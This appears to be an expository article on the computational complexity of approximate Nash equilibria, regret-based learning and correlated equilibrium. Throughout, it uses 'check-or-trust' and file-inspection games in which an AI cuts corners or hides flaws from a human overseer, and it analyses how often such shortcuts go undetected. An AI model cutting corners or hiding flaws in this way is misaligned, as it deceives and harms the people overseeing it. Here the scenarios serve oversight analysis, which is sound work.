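The sampling requires already knowing the equilibrium. But the argument shows that a good pair of small mixtures exists, so an algorithm can find one by checking every such pair, and each check is easy. This takes about *N*^(log *N*/ε²) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This running time is *quasipolynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows, but only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the input size. For *N* = 1,000, *N*^(log₂ *N*) is about 10^30, compared with about 10^301 for 2^*N*.

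Quasipolynomial algorithms can still be useless in practice. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta used a somewhat looser bound than the one above, with *k* = 12 ln *N*/ε². For a million actions and ε = 0.1, each mixture has about 16,600 draws, and there are more than 10^70,000 pairs of mixtures. The tighter bound reduces *k* to about 3,000, which still leaves more than 10^17,000 pairs.

The search has the advantage of finding an approximation to every equilibrium of the game, so it can also find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is within ε of the best, as Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014) point out in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Finding the best exact equilibrium is NP-hard, but this problem is easier because the algorithm may relax both the equilibrium condition and the total payoff.

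### What polynomial time can guarantee

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger values of ε. A simple one, which Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published in 2006, guarantees a 1/2-Nash equilibrium. It picks any action for the first player, finds the second player's best response to it, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The first player plays each of its two actions with probability 1/2, and the second player always plays its response. Half of the first player's mixture is a best response, so the first player can gain at most 1/2 by deviating. The second player is best responding to the other half, so it can also gain at most 1/2.

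In check-or-trust, the algorithm can start with the human trusting. The AI's best response is to cut corners, and the human's best response to that is to check. The algorithm therefore has the human check half the time and the AI cut corners every time. The human could gain 1.5 by switching strategies and the AI could gain 1, or 0.375 and 0.25 after rescaling. These gains are well within the guarantee, but the result is far from the exact equilibrium, where the AI cuts corners a quarter of the time.

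Better algorithms use descent to reduce the larger of the two amounts that the players could gain by switching from their current mixtures. This number is zero exactly at the equilibria. An algorithm that Tsaknakis and Spirakis published in 2007 starts with an arbitrary pair of mixtures and solves a linear program to find the small change that reduces the number fastest. It makes that change and repeats until no small change helps appreciably.

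The descent can get stuck at a pair of strategies that is not close to equilibrium. The linear program's dual (a companion problem that certifies that no better direction exists) then supplies a second pair, and the algorithm tries certain blends of the two pairs. Tsaknakis and Spirakis proved that the best candidate is always a 0.3393-Nash equilibrium or better, up to an arbitrarily small constant. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 refinement of the method lowered this to 1/3, and Li and Li reached about 0.3095 in 2026, an improvement of only 0.03 in nearly two decades.

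The guarantees get worse as the number of players grows. Suppose an algorithm finds α-Nash equilibria for some number of players, and we add one more. We fix an arbitrary action for the newcomer, use the algorithm to find an α-Nash equilibrium among the others, and find the newcomer's best response to it. The newcomer plays the fixed action with probability λ and the best response otherwise. By deviating, the newcomer can gain at most λ, and each of the others at most λα + (1 − λ). These bounds are equal when λ = 1/(2 − α), which is the new guarantee.

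Starting from 0.3095 for two players, this method gives about 0.59 for three. Li, Li and Deng's algorithm for three players does better, achieving 1/2. Extending their result the same way gives 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 8/9 for ten. Any set of strategies is a 1-Nash equilibrium, so a guarantee of 8/9 rules out very little.

### Lower bounds for two players

An ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game can be found in polynomial time for ε = 0.3095 and in quasipolynomial time for any fixed ε. These results leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could handle every fixed ε. Proving PPAD-completeness is not a promising way to rule out such an algorithm. If the problem were PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, the search over small mixtures would solve every problem in PPAD in quasipolynomial time, which few theorists believe is possible.

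The lower bounds instead rely on PPAD-ETH, the quantitative assumption that solving END-OF-LINE, the problem of following a line from a known start to an end, takes 2^Ω̃(*n*) time, where *n* is the length of the circuits' description. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than *n* by a factor of some power of log *n*. A reduction can transfer this hardness to games if it doesn't make the game too large.

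*Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) uses a technique called *birthday repetition*. It starts with a game among 2*n* small players in two rows of *n*, where each player has two actions and interacts with three players in the other row. In the new game, two big players, Alice and Bob, each control one row. If each of their actions named one small player and a choice for it, random actions by Alice and Bob would interact with probability only 3/*n*, so a substantial incentive in the original game would become tiny in the new one.

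So each action specifies a block of about √*n* small players and a choice for each member. Each row has √*n* blocks, which makes *n* pairs of blocks for the 3*n* interactions, an average of three per pair. The technique is named after the birthday paradox because moderately large random groups are surprisingly likely to have something in common. Alice and Bob also play hide-and-seek, each trying to guess a set containing the other's block, which stops them from favouring particular blocks.

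A block of √*n* small players has 2^√*n* possible combinations of choices, so *N* is roughly 2^√*n* and log *N* is roughly √*n*. If the original game takes 2^*n* steps to solve, the two-player game must take about *N*^(log *N*) steps, which matches the running time of the search over small mixtures.

However, an ε-Nash equilibrium limits only Alice's average gain from deviating, so she can make bad choices in a small share of her blocks. The reduction therefore needs a game that remains hard to solve even if a solution can leave a small fraction of the small players dissatisfied. Babichenko and colleagues conjectured that such games exist and called the conjecture *PCP for PPAD*.

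The PCP for PPAD conjecture concerns arithmetic circuits whose wires may form loops. It holds that, for some constants ε, δ > 0, END-OF-LINE reduces to finding wire values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε. The reduction must also be *quasilinear*, meaning that the circuit is larger than the original instance by at most a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the instance's size. The name refers to probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Similarly, a verifier can test a proposed solution to the circuit by examining a few random gates.

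*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved, assuming only PPAD-ETH and not the conjecture, that for some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes *N*^((log *N*)^(1−o(1))) time, where o(1) shrinks to zero as *N* grows. The proof converts a line into a continuous function *f* whose approximate fixed points reveal the line's endpoints. It then uses *f* to build a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a point. Alice earns more the closer her point is to Bob's, and Bob earns more the closer his is to *f* of Alice's, so both are satisfied only near a fixed point.

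Each of Alice's and Bob's actions can describe only about √*n* of the point's *n* coordinates, so Bob must compute parts of *f* from small parts of Alice's point. Rubinstein used error-correcting codes to make *f* move many coordinates at once except near the endpoints, so that a solution's errors cannot be confined to a few coordinates. Probabilistically checkable proofs then made it possible to compute *f* piece by piece.

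Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", in which an unreleased model proved the conjecture. Results that needed both the conjecture and PPAD-ETH now need only PPAD-ETH, and those that needed only the conjecture are now ordinary PPAD-hardness theorems. One of these theorems, in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), concerns finding approximate equilibria in markets that allocate goods without money.

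*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) is among the results that benefit. Birthday repetition had left open whether running time must grow as fast with accuracy as it does in the search over small mixtures, where halving ε multiplies the exponent by four. With blocks of size *b*, payoffs shrink by a factor of about *b*²/*n*, and ε can be no larger than that. Since log *N* is roughly *b*, this gives a lower bound of only *N*^(log *N*/ε), in which halving ε doubles the exponent.

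Golowich closed the gap by giving Alice a few large blocks and Bob many small ones. Listing every combination of choices for a large block would give Alice too many actions, so she gets a small selection whose mixtures can still represent any assignment to the block, at a reduced scale. If Bob's blocks have size *t*, payoffs now shrink only by a factor of about *t*/√*n*, and log *N* is still roughly *t*. The bound's exponent is (log *N*/ε²)^(1−o(1)), so the search over small mixtures is essentially optimal as ε shrinks, provided ε stays well above 1/√*N*. Golowich generated the result with GPT-5.6 Sol.

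These theorems still leave a large gap for two players. Rubinstein's constant is unspecified, so a polynomial-time algorithm for finding 0.05-Nash equilibria would not contradict any of them.

### Lower bounds with more players

Much more is known about games that can have many players. Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026 that, under PPAD-ETH, for every fixed ε below 1 there is some number of players at which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes quasipolynomial time, even if the game is given as a full payoff table. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee an ε-Nash equilibrium for every number of players.

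The proof takes a game *G* in which even a very accurate approximate equilibrium is hard to find, and builds a larger game in which a crude approximate equilibrium is enough to find an accurate one for *G*. Each player of the larger game names a list of plans, each specifying one action for every player of *G*. A scoring rule then goes through the lists round by round. In each round, it pools everyone's current plans, scores each plan by how well its actions would do against the pool, and removes a fixed share of the total weight from the lowest-scoring plans. A player receives 1 if its list never loses any weight and 0 otherwise.

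If each round removes 2.5 per cent of the remaining weight, the average payoff after 119 rounds is less than 0.05, so few players can succeed. Suppose that in every round a substantial share of the pool consists of plans that score well below the best one. The rule can then remove weight from those plans alone, so a player who named the best plan in every round would almost certainly keep its full weight and receive 1, as long as there are enough players that one player's switch hardly affects the pool. Players could therefore gain about 0.95 on average by switching, which means their strategies were not a 0.9-Nash equilibrium. At a 0.9-Nash equilibrium, then, nearly the whole pool must score close to the best in at least one round, and the pool in that round gives an accurate approximate equilibrium of *G*.

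The same construction works even if the solution may ignore any fixed fraction of the players, short of all of them. So a designer who hopes that a large population of people and AI systems will settle near an equilibrium can't avoid the difficulty by ignoring a minority of them.

Restricting how players interact can help. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player interactions, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees about 1/2 for any number of players. In games where every player has two actions and interacts with only a few others, players can achieve 1/2 by each tossing a coin, since each then chooses its better action half the time. Deligkas and colleagues used their PURE-CIRCUIT problem to show that doing better than 1/2 in such games is PPAD-hard.

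Rubinstein also proved a lower bound that needs no assumption about running times. It applies to algorithms that can learn the payoffs only by asking about one combination of actions at a time, as when the only way to learn them is by trial and error. For some constant ε, such an algorithm needs a number of questions exponential in *n* to find an ε-Nash equilibrium of a game with *n* players.

### What the refutation of ETH changes

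PPAD-ETH is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses each contain three literals. According to ETH, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) time on formulas with *n* variables. OpenAI refuted this on 26 October 2026. Its algorithm, explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), runs in 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) time, up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments.

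The saving is real but extremely small. With a million variables, ignoring constant factors, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 970,000. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that OpenAI's algorithm uses only exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

The new algorithms are consistent with PPAD-ETH as originally stated. As Deng and colleagues note, the algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of at most a power of log *n*, which the tilde in 2^Ω̃(*n*) allows. Even an equally large improvement for END-OF-LINE would not contradict the hypothesis. The lower bounds of Rubinstein, Deng and colleagues, and Golowich for Nash equilibria therefore still stand.

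The refutation weakens the case for PPAD-ETH. Rubinstein supported it in 2016 partly by pointing out that researchers widely used the analogous assumption for NP, which has turned out to be false. The remaining support comes from black-box lower bounds, which show that an algorithm that can only run the circuits, not look inside them, must make exponentially many queries. Searching for a satisfying assignment has a similar black-box lower bound, but 3-SAT algorithms beat it by using the structure of the formula.

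But ruling out polynomial-time algorithms requires a much weaker assumption than PPAD-ETH. Babichenko and colleagues remarked that birthday repetition still gives a quasipolynomial lower bound if the circuit problem takes 2^(*n*^α) time for some α above 1/2. Now that PCP for PPAD has been proved, it is enough to assume that END-OF-LINE takes this long. To undermine the conclusion, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from about *n* to about √*n*, and dividing it by powers of log *n* leaves it far larger than that.

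Results that assumed ETH itself need to be restated. The most relevant is the theorem of Braverman and colleagues about near-best equilibria. They translated a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables into a two-player game with about 2^√*n* actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the formula is satisfiable, the game has an equilibrium in which the players' average payoff is 1. If it is unsatisfiable, every approximate equilibrium has an average payoff below some constant less than 1. Under ETH, finding an approximate equilibrium with a nearly optimal total payoff therefore required quasipolynomial time.

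The translation is still correct, so a polynomial-time algorithm for near-best equilibria would solve 3-SAT in about 2^√*n* time. For a million variables, the exponent would be about 1,000, compared with 970,000 for the new algorithm. One can therefore restate the theorem under the weaker hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) time for any fixed *c* below 1. OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict this hypothesis, which gives almost the same quasipolynomial bound. Golowich's paper also has a second theorem, about estimating how often two cooperating players can win a game in which a referee asks them independent questions. That theorem also assumes ETH and needs a similar restatement.

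There is separate evidence that near-best equilibria are hard to find. Hazan and Krauthgamer showed that an efficient algorithm for finding them could be used to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, a task for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Their argument does not use ETH, but it assumes that random instances are hard, which is a stronger kind of assumption than worst-case hardness.

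### What a small ε leaves open

An equilibrium guarantee is usually about exact equilibria. If an algorithm or a training process reaches only an ε-Nash equilibrium, the proof has to cover every ε-Nash equilibrium, and some of these may be very different from any exact equilibrium.

An approximate equilibrium can give every player a higher payoff than any exact one. Braverman and colleagues mention the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds. Suppose each player gets 0.6 per round when both cooperate, 0.2 when both defect, and 1 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. At every exact Nash equilibrium, both players defect in every round. Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. The best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 0.4 once, or an average of 0.004 per round over 100 rounds. This pair of strategies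 is therefore a 0.004-Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player three times the exact equilibrium payoff.

In check-or-trust, an approximate equilibrium can leave many more shortcuts undetected than the exact one. Suppose the AI cuts corners 96 per cent of the time and the human checks 57 per cent of the time. After rescaling, each player could gain about 0.31 by switching, and at most 0.308, so this pair meets the best guarantee available in polynomial time. Yet 41 per cent of tasks contain an undetected shortcut, compared with 19 per cent at the exact equilibrium. An algorithm could easily do better on such a small game, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

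Even when ε is much smaller, an approximate equilibrium can be far from an exact one. Suppose the AI gains 0.01 rather than 1 from an undetected shortcut. If the human always trusts and the AI always complies, the human cannot do better by switching, and the AI could gain only 0.01, or about 0.003 after rescaling. At the only exact equilibrium, however, the AI still cuts corners a quarter of the time, because that rate depends on the human's payoffs. Reducing the AI's gain further would bring ε as close to zero as we like, but the AI's behaviour would remain just as far from its behaviour at the exact equilibrium.

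Shrinking ε in this way also does not reduce the harm, since the human still loses 4 if the AI takes its tiny gain. A tiny incentive might be reassuring if the AI reliably ignored tiny incentives, but the equilibrium concept does not imply that it does.

Rescaling can hide harm too. If an undetected shortcut in the original game gives the human a payoff of −1,000 instead of −4, the AI cuts corners one time in a thousand at the exact equilibrium, and the human's expected payoff is −1. The human's payoffs span 1,000 units, so ε = 0.01 allows the human to be 10 units short of a best response. In one 0.01-Nash equilibrium, the human checks 24 per cent of the time and the AI cuts corners 1.4 per cent of the time, fourteen times the rate at the exact equilibrium. The human's expected payoff falls to about −11. When one outcome is catastrophic, an error that looks negligible on a scale from 0 to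 1 can be larger than all the ordinary losses in the game.

An approximate guarantee is more useful when the undesirable action is clearly worse for the AI. If cutting corners earns the AI at least *m* less than complying, given what the human does, then an AI that cuts corners with probability *q* could gain at least *qm* by always complying. At an ε-Nash equilibrium, *q* can therefore be at most ε/*m*. (Under a stricter notion, the *well-supported* approximate equilibrium, players may use only actions within ε of the best, so *q* would be zero whenever *m* is larger than ε. The small mixtures that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's method searches for can meet this standard as well.)

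If the human checks half the time in the original check-or-trust game, the AI's expected payoff is 1 lower from cutting corners than from complying. An AI within 0.15 of a best response therefore cuts corners at most 15 per cent of the time. But the human would then do better to stop checking, so this bound holds only if something other than self-interest, such as a rule or a contract, keeps the human checking.

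## Equilibria that can be computed: zero-sum games and correlated play

Finding an equilibrium becomes easy if the players' interests are exactly opposed, or if the players can correlate their actions instead of randomising independently. The methods for both cases require a payoff table small enough to write down, or some structure that replaces it.

### Zero-sum games as linear programs

Suppose an AI system hides a flaw in file A or file B, and a person has time to inspect only one. The person loses 4 by missing a flaw in file A and 1 by missing a flaw in file B, and the AI gains whatever the person loses. If the person inspects A with probability *x*, the expected loss is 4(1 − *x*) when the flaw is in A and *x* when it is in B. To minimize the worst-case expected loss *v*, the person chooses *x* between 0 and 1 to make *v* as small as possible, subject to *v* ≥ 4(1 − *x*) and *v* ≥ *x*.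 This is a linear program, and its solution is *x* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.8.

The AI also has a linear program. If it hides the flaw in A with probability *y*, it gains 4*y* when the person inspects B and 1 − *y* when the person inspects A. It can guarantee itself at most 0.8, by setting *y* = 0.2, so it usually hides the flaw in B, the less important file. The two players' optimal values agree because their programs are duals of each other, and a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value. The same holds for a payoff table of any size, where each player's program has one variable per action of that player and one constraint per action of the opponent. This gives John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, and the two optimal strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

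Linear programming works for zero-sum games because neither player needs a model of the other. The AI's best response is also the worst case for the person, so the person can plan for the worst case and ignore what the AI believes. The players also don't have to agree on an equilibrium, because any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other, and every equilibrium has the same value. Approximation is also safer than in general-sum games, since each player's strategy in an ε-Nash equilibrium guarantees that player at least the game's value minus 2ε against any opponent.

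Players can also plan for the worst case in general-sum games, but the result may not be an equilibrium. In check-or-trust, the human's worst-case plan is to check every time. This catches every shortcut and gives the human a payoff of −1, the same as at the Nash equilibrium, but something other than self-interest has to keep the human checking.

Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming have existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, these algorithms are only *weakly* polynomial, because the number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the input. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) dates OpenAI's *strongly polynomial* algorithm to 24 November. This algorithm removes the dependence on digits, so the bound on the number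 of operations is the same whether a missed flaw means a loss of 4 or 10^100, although each operation takes longer on longer numbers.

This doesn't make any new class of zero-sum games tractable, because zero-sum games with payoff tables already had efficient algorithms. Another result on Kalai's list does add a new class, with a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information. In these games, play moves through a finite set of positions, partly by chance, and both players always see the current position.

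### Learning from regret

Players can also approach the equilibrium of a zero-sum game by learning from repeated play. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned over the whole run by always playing the single action that turned out best. An algorithm called Hedge, or multiplicative weights, keeps regret low against any opponent. It gives each action a starting weight of 1 and plays actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every action by e^(η*r*), where *r* is what that action would have earned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η sets the speed of learning.

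In check-or-trust, the rescaled payoffs give the human 0.75 for checking, whatever the AI does, and for trusting, 1 if the AI complies and 0 if it cuts corners. With η = 0.4, a human who initially checks with probability 50 per cent will check with probability 57 per cent after the AI cuts corners once. If the AI complies in the next round, that probability falls to 55 per cent.

The bound on Hedge's regret comes from tracking the total weight, which starts at *N* for *N* actions. If the algorithm's expected payoff in a round is *g*, the update multiplies the total weight by at most e^(η*g* + η²/8), by a lemma of Hoeffding's. Let *G* be the algorithm's total payoff over *T* rounds and *B* the total for the best single action. The final weight is at most *N*e^(η*G* + η²*T*/8), but it is at least e^(η*B*), the weight of the best action alone. Taking logarithms gives

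*B* − *G* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *N*/*T*). Dividing by *T* then shows that the average regret is at most √(ln *N*/(2*T*)). With 1,000 actions, about 1,400 rounds are enough to bring it down to 0.05, and with a million actions, twice as many rounds are enough.

Hedge requires the player to know what every action would have earned. A player who sees only the payoff of the action it took needs a number of rounds at least proportional to *N*, as Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) note in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*.

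Suppose that the person and the AI in the file game both have average regret of at most δ, and let *u* be the AI's average gain. Because the AI's regret is low, no hiding place would have earned it more than *u* + δ against the person's average strategy. Because the person's regret is low, no way of inspecting would have reduced the person's loss below *u* − δ against the AI's average strategy. If both play their average strategies, the AI's gain lies between *u* − δ and *u* + δ, so neither player can gain more than 2δ by deviating. The average strategies therefore form a 2δ-Nash equilibrium.

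This argument works only if the AI's gain equals the person's loss, so that both regret bounds apply to the same number. In a general-sum game the bounds apply to different payoffs, and players who independently play their average strategies can earn less than they did before averaging. Suppose a person and an AI system each choose one of two file formats, and each receives 1 if the formats match. If they both use the first format on odd days and the second on even days, they always match. Each uses each format half the time, but if they chose independently at those frequencies, they would match only half the time.

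### Correlated equilibrium

The record of joint play shows how the players' actions are correlated, which is lost when each player's actions are averaged separately. Correlated play can be modeled with a trusted device that draws a pair of actions from some distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if neither player can gain by departing from its recommended action. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if neither player can gain by ignoring the device and always playing one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. When all players have low regret, their record of joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

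For check-or-trust, let the device recommend each pair of actions with these probabilities.

| | AI complies | AI cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Human checks** | *a* | *b* |
| **Human trusts** | *c* | *d* |

A human told to check obeys if *a* ≤ 3*b*, because trusting would save 1 when the AI complies and cost an extra 3 when it cuts corners. An AI told to cut corners obeys if 3*b* ≤ *d*. A human told to trust obeys if 3*d* ≤ *c*, and an AI told to comply obeys if *c* ≤ 3*a*. Together, these give *a* ≤ 3*b* ≤ *d* ≤ *c*/3 ≤ *a*, so all four quantities are equal. The only solution is *a* = 3/16, *b* = 1/16, *c* = 9/16 and *d* = 3/16, which is the Nash equilibrium. A shared signal therefore cannot reduce the rate of undetected shortcuts unless it also changes the payoffs.

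The coarse version gives the same answer, because a player with two actions who always plays one of them changes only what they do when the device recommends the other. So if the human and the AI both use Hedge for long enough, then averaged over the whole run, the human checks about a quarter of the time and the AI cuts corners about a quarter of the time. Their probabilities in each round may still keep cycling.

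With more actions, coarse correlated equilibria can be much worse. In the file-format game, suppose the AI can also use either format wastefully, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 whatever the person does. The device tosses a coin and tells both players to use the same format, with the AI always using the wasteful version. The AI earns 0.9. If it ignored the device and always used one format efficiently, it would match only half the time and earn 0.5. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the AI always chooses an action that is strictly worse than another available to it. Hedge would soon stop choosing wasteful actions because their totals keep falling behind, but low regret alone does not rule them out. A correlated equilibrium does rule them out, because an AI told to use the first format wastefully would gain 0.1 by using it efficiently.

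The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the joint probabilities, so linear programming can find one exactly for a two-player payoff table. It can also find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or the one where a given action is least likely. The corresponding problems for Nash equilibria are NP-hard. For many succinct games with many players, the linear program is exponentially large, but versions of the ellipsoid method can still find a correlated equilibrium. Roughgarden sees these results as a reason to prefer correlated equilibrium to Nash equilibrium for predicting behaviour.

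### Swap regret

To reach a correlated equilibrium by learning, players need low *swap regret*. This compares a player's record with the best rule for replacing actions, such as "whenever I trusted, I should have checked", whereas ordinary regret compares it with one fixed action. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) traces the idea to weather forecasting. If it rained on only 40 per cent of the days for which a forecaster predicted a 70 per cent chance, the forecaster regrets not having replaced every 70 with a 40. The wasteful AI in the file-format game has no ordinary regret, but its swap regret is 0.1 per round.

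Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's standard method from 2007 runs a separate copy of an algorithm such as Hedge for each action. The copy for "trust" learns what the player should do when it would otherwise trust. In each round, the method solves a system of linear equations to find a mixture that the copies' advice leaves unchanged. It needs about *N* log *N*/ε² rounds to reduce average swap regret to ε. (An alternative by Gilles Stoltz and Gábor Lugosi controls *internal regret*, which allows only one replacement at a time. As *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out, internal regret can be smaller than swap regret by a factor of *N*, so a low value means little when *N* is enormous.)

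In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein, and independently Dagan and colleagues, found algorithms that need only about (log *N*/ε)^O(1/ε) rounds. For a fixed ε, this is an exponential improvement in *N*, but the number of rounds grows very quickly as ε shrinks. Dagan and colleagues show that if an algorithm achieves ordinary regret ε in *M* rounds, theirs achieves swap regret ε + 1/*d* in *M*^*d* rounds. With 1,000 actions and a target of 0.1, using Hedge and the best choice of *d*, this formula gives about 10^49 rounds, while the older method needs roughly 700,000, ignoring constant factors. Both papers also prove lower bounds showing that some such trade-off is unavoidable, since the number of rounds must grow either roughly in proportion to *N* or exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

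The new algorithms are most useful when *N* is very large and a rough approximation is enough. In a game written as a tree of moves, the number of pure strategies is exponential in the size of the tree. Both papers give algorithms that find ε-correlated equilibria of such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree for any fixed ε, which many researchers had thought intractable.

### What low regret does not guarantee

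A guarantee proved for Nash equilibria may not hold for correlated equilibria, which usually include some that are not Nash equilibria. This matters little in two-player zero-sum games, because even in a coarse correlated equilibrium each player's own action probabilities form an optimal strategy. In other games, the proof has to cover the additional equilibria.

To correlate their play in a single interaction, the human and the AI also need a device that both trust to draw the signal and keep each part private. When they learn from repeated play, their shared history replaces the device, but the equilibrium then describes play across all the rounds rather than in the next one. An average regret of 0.05 over 1,400 rounds totals 70, which would allow 70 rounds in which a player received the worst possible payoff when the best was available.

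Low regret can rule out cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 1 for defecting against a cooperator, two players who always cooperate each have a regret of 0.4 per round. Regret is calculated with the other player's past actions held fixed, so it leaves out the retaliation that defection would have provoked. If both players have low regret, they must defect in nearly every round.

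### Why learning does not get around PPAD

Players who try to learn a Nash equilibrium by adjusting to each other face the same computational limit as an algorithm that computes one directly. If each step of the learning process takes polynomial time and the process reaches an equilibrium in polynomially many steps, then a computer can find the equilibrium in polynomial time by simulating all the players. Unless P = PPAD, no such process works for every two-player game. This also applies to training AI systems against each other or against a simulated human.

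A learning process is *uncoupled* if each player adjusts without using the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no uncoupled dynamics of the kind they study can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. The result does not depend on any assumption about computational complexity.

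In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled procedures can succeed if players experiment at random and have some memory. Remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach a pure Nash equilibrium when one exists. For example, each player can repeat its action if no player's action changed between the last two rounds and its own was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. The players settle once they happen to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row. But this can take about 10^12 rounds in a game with two players, 1,000 actions each and one pure equilibrium.

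Results in communication complexity show that no uncoupled process can be much faster than exhaustive search on every game. When each player knows only its own payoff table, the number of bits the players must exchange to find an ε-Nash equilibrium matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the number of rounds the fastest uncoupled process needs. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proved that, for some constant ε, two-player games with *N* actions per player require a number of bits that grows at least as fast as some power of *N*. It also proved that the number of bits grows at least exponentially with the number of players when each has two actions. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the two-player bound to *N*^(2−o(1)), nearly as many bits as it takes to send an entire payoff table.

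These bounds hold even if both players have unlimited computing power, so they would still hold if P = PPAD. The players could write down an ε-Nash equilibrium in about (log *N*)² bits, so the length of the answer is not the obstacle. For a fixed ε, they can find a coarse correlated equilibrium by exchanging about that many bits, and the 2023 algorithms find a correlated equilibrium with a number of bits polynomial in log *N*. The bounds do not cover every ε. Göös and Rubinstein cite a protocol that finds a 0.382-Nash equilibrium with very little communication.

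In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that, unless P = PPAD, no process with easy steps reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even with exponentially many rounds and players who know the whole game. The known hardness results don't settle this, because a slow process would not give a fast algorithm. A 2023 theorem had already ruled out a strong form of convergence, but only for an unusual game in which numerical coincidences create a continuum of equilibria.

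Biggar and colleagues prove three special cases. The simplest covers processes that always move in a straight line toward one chosen equilibrium. One step determines the line, and they show that finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy, so if the steps were easy to compute, P would equal PPAD. A more complex case covers processes that divide the space of strategies into regions, each with an equilibrium that attracts the players. If these steps were easy to compute, a step from a random starting point would almost certainly show whether the game has more than one equilibrium. NP would then equal RP, the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with errors on only one side.

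Their broadest theorem covers any process with an easily computed measure of progress that changes in the same direction at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If the steps were also easy to compute, finding a Nash equilibrium would be a local search problem, so every problem in PPAD would also belong to PLS, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

The general conjecture remains open. Biggar and colleagues also prove that, if P ≠ PPAD, a standard type of proof cannot establish it. Such a proof would use an algorithm that queries the process at polynomially many points and finds an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary can answer every query with a tiny step that the algorithm could have computed itself, and still describe a convergent process that fits all the answers. Even if the conjecture is false, a convergent process would be too slow on some games to support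 a practical guarantee.

### Zero-sum games too large to write down

The linear program for a zero-sum game has one variable for each of a player's actions. A zero-sum game as large as the thirty-step version of check-or-trust would need about a billion variables and a billion constraints. With a hundred steps, it would need about 10^30 of each. The strongly polynomial algorithm does not help, because its running time still grows with the size of the linear program.

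The number of rounds Hedge needs grows only with ln *N*. For a billion actions and an average regret of 0.05, about 4,200 rounds are enough. But each round updates a billion weights, and in a game with a hundred steps there would be too many weights for a computer to store. For games this large, Hedge is practical only when the game's structure allows a shortcut. In games like poker, players can minimise regret separately at each decision point, which takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. But the tree itself can be too large. Thirty rounds of check-or-trust, with both players remembering everything, have about 10^18 possible histories.

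No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every succinct zero-sum game unless P = NP. Suppose one player assigns a truth value to each of the *n* variables in a logical formula, and the other player has only one action, which does nothing. The first player wins 1 from the second if the assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. The value of this game is 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if none does, so even estimating the value to within 0.4 is NP-hard. Because only one player has a choice, the difficulty comes from finding a best response rather than from making two strategies consistent.

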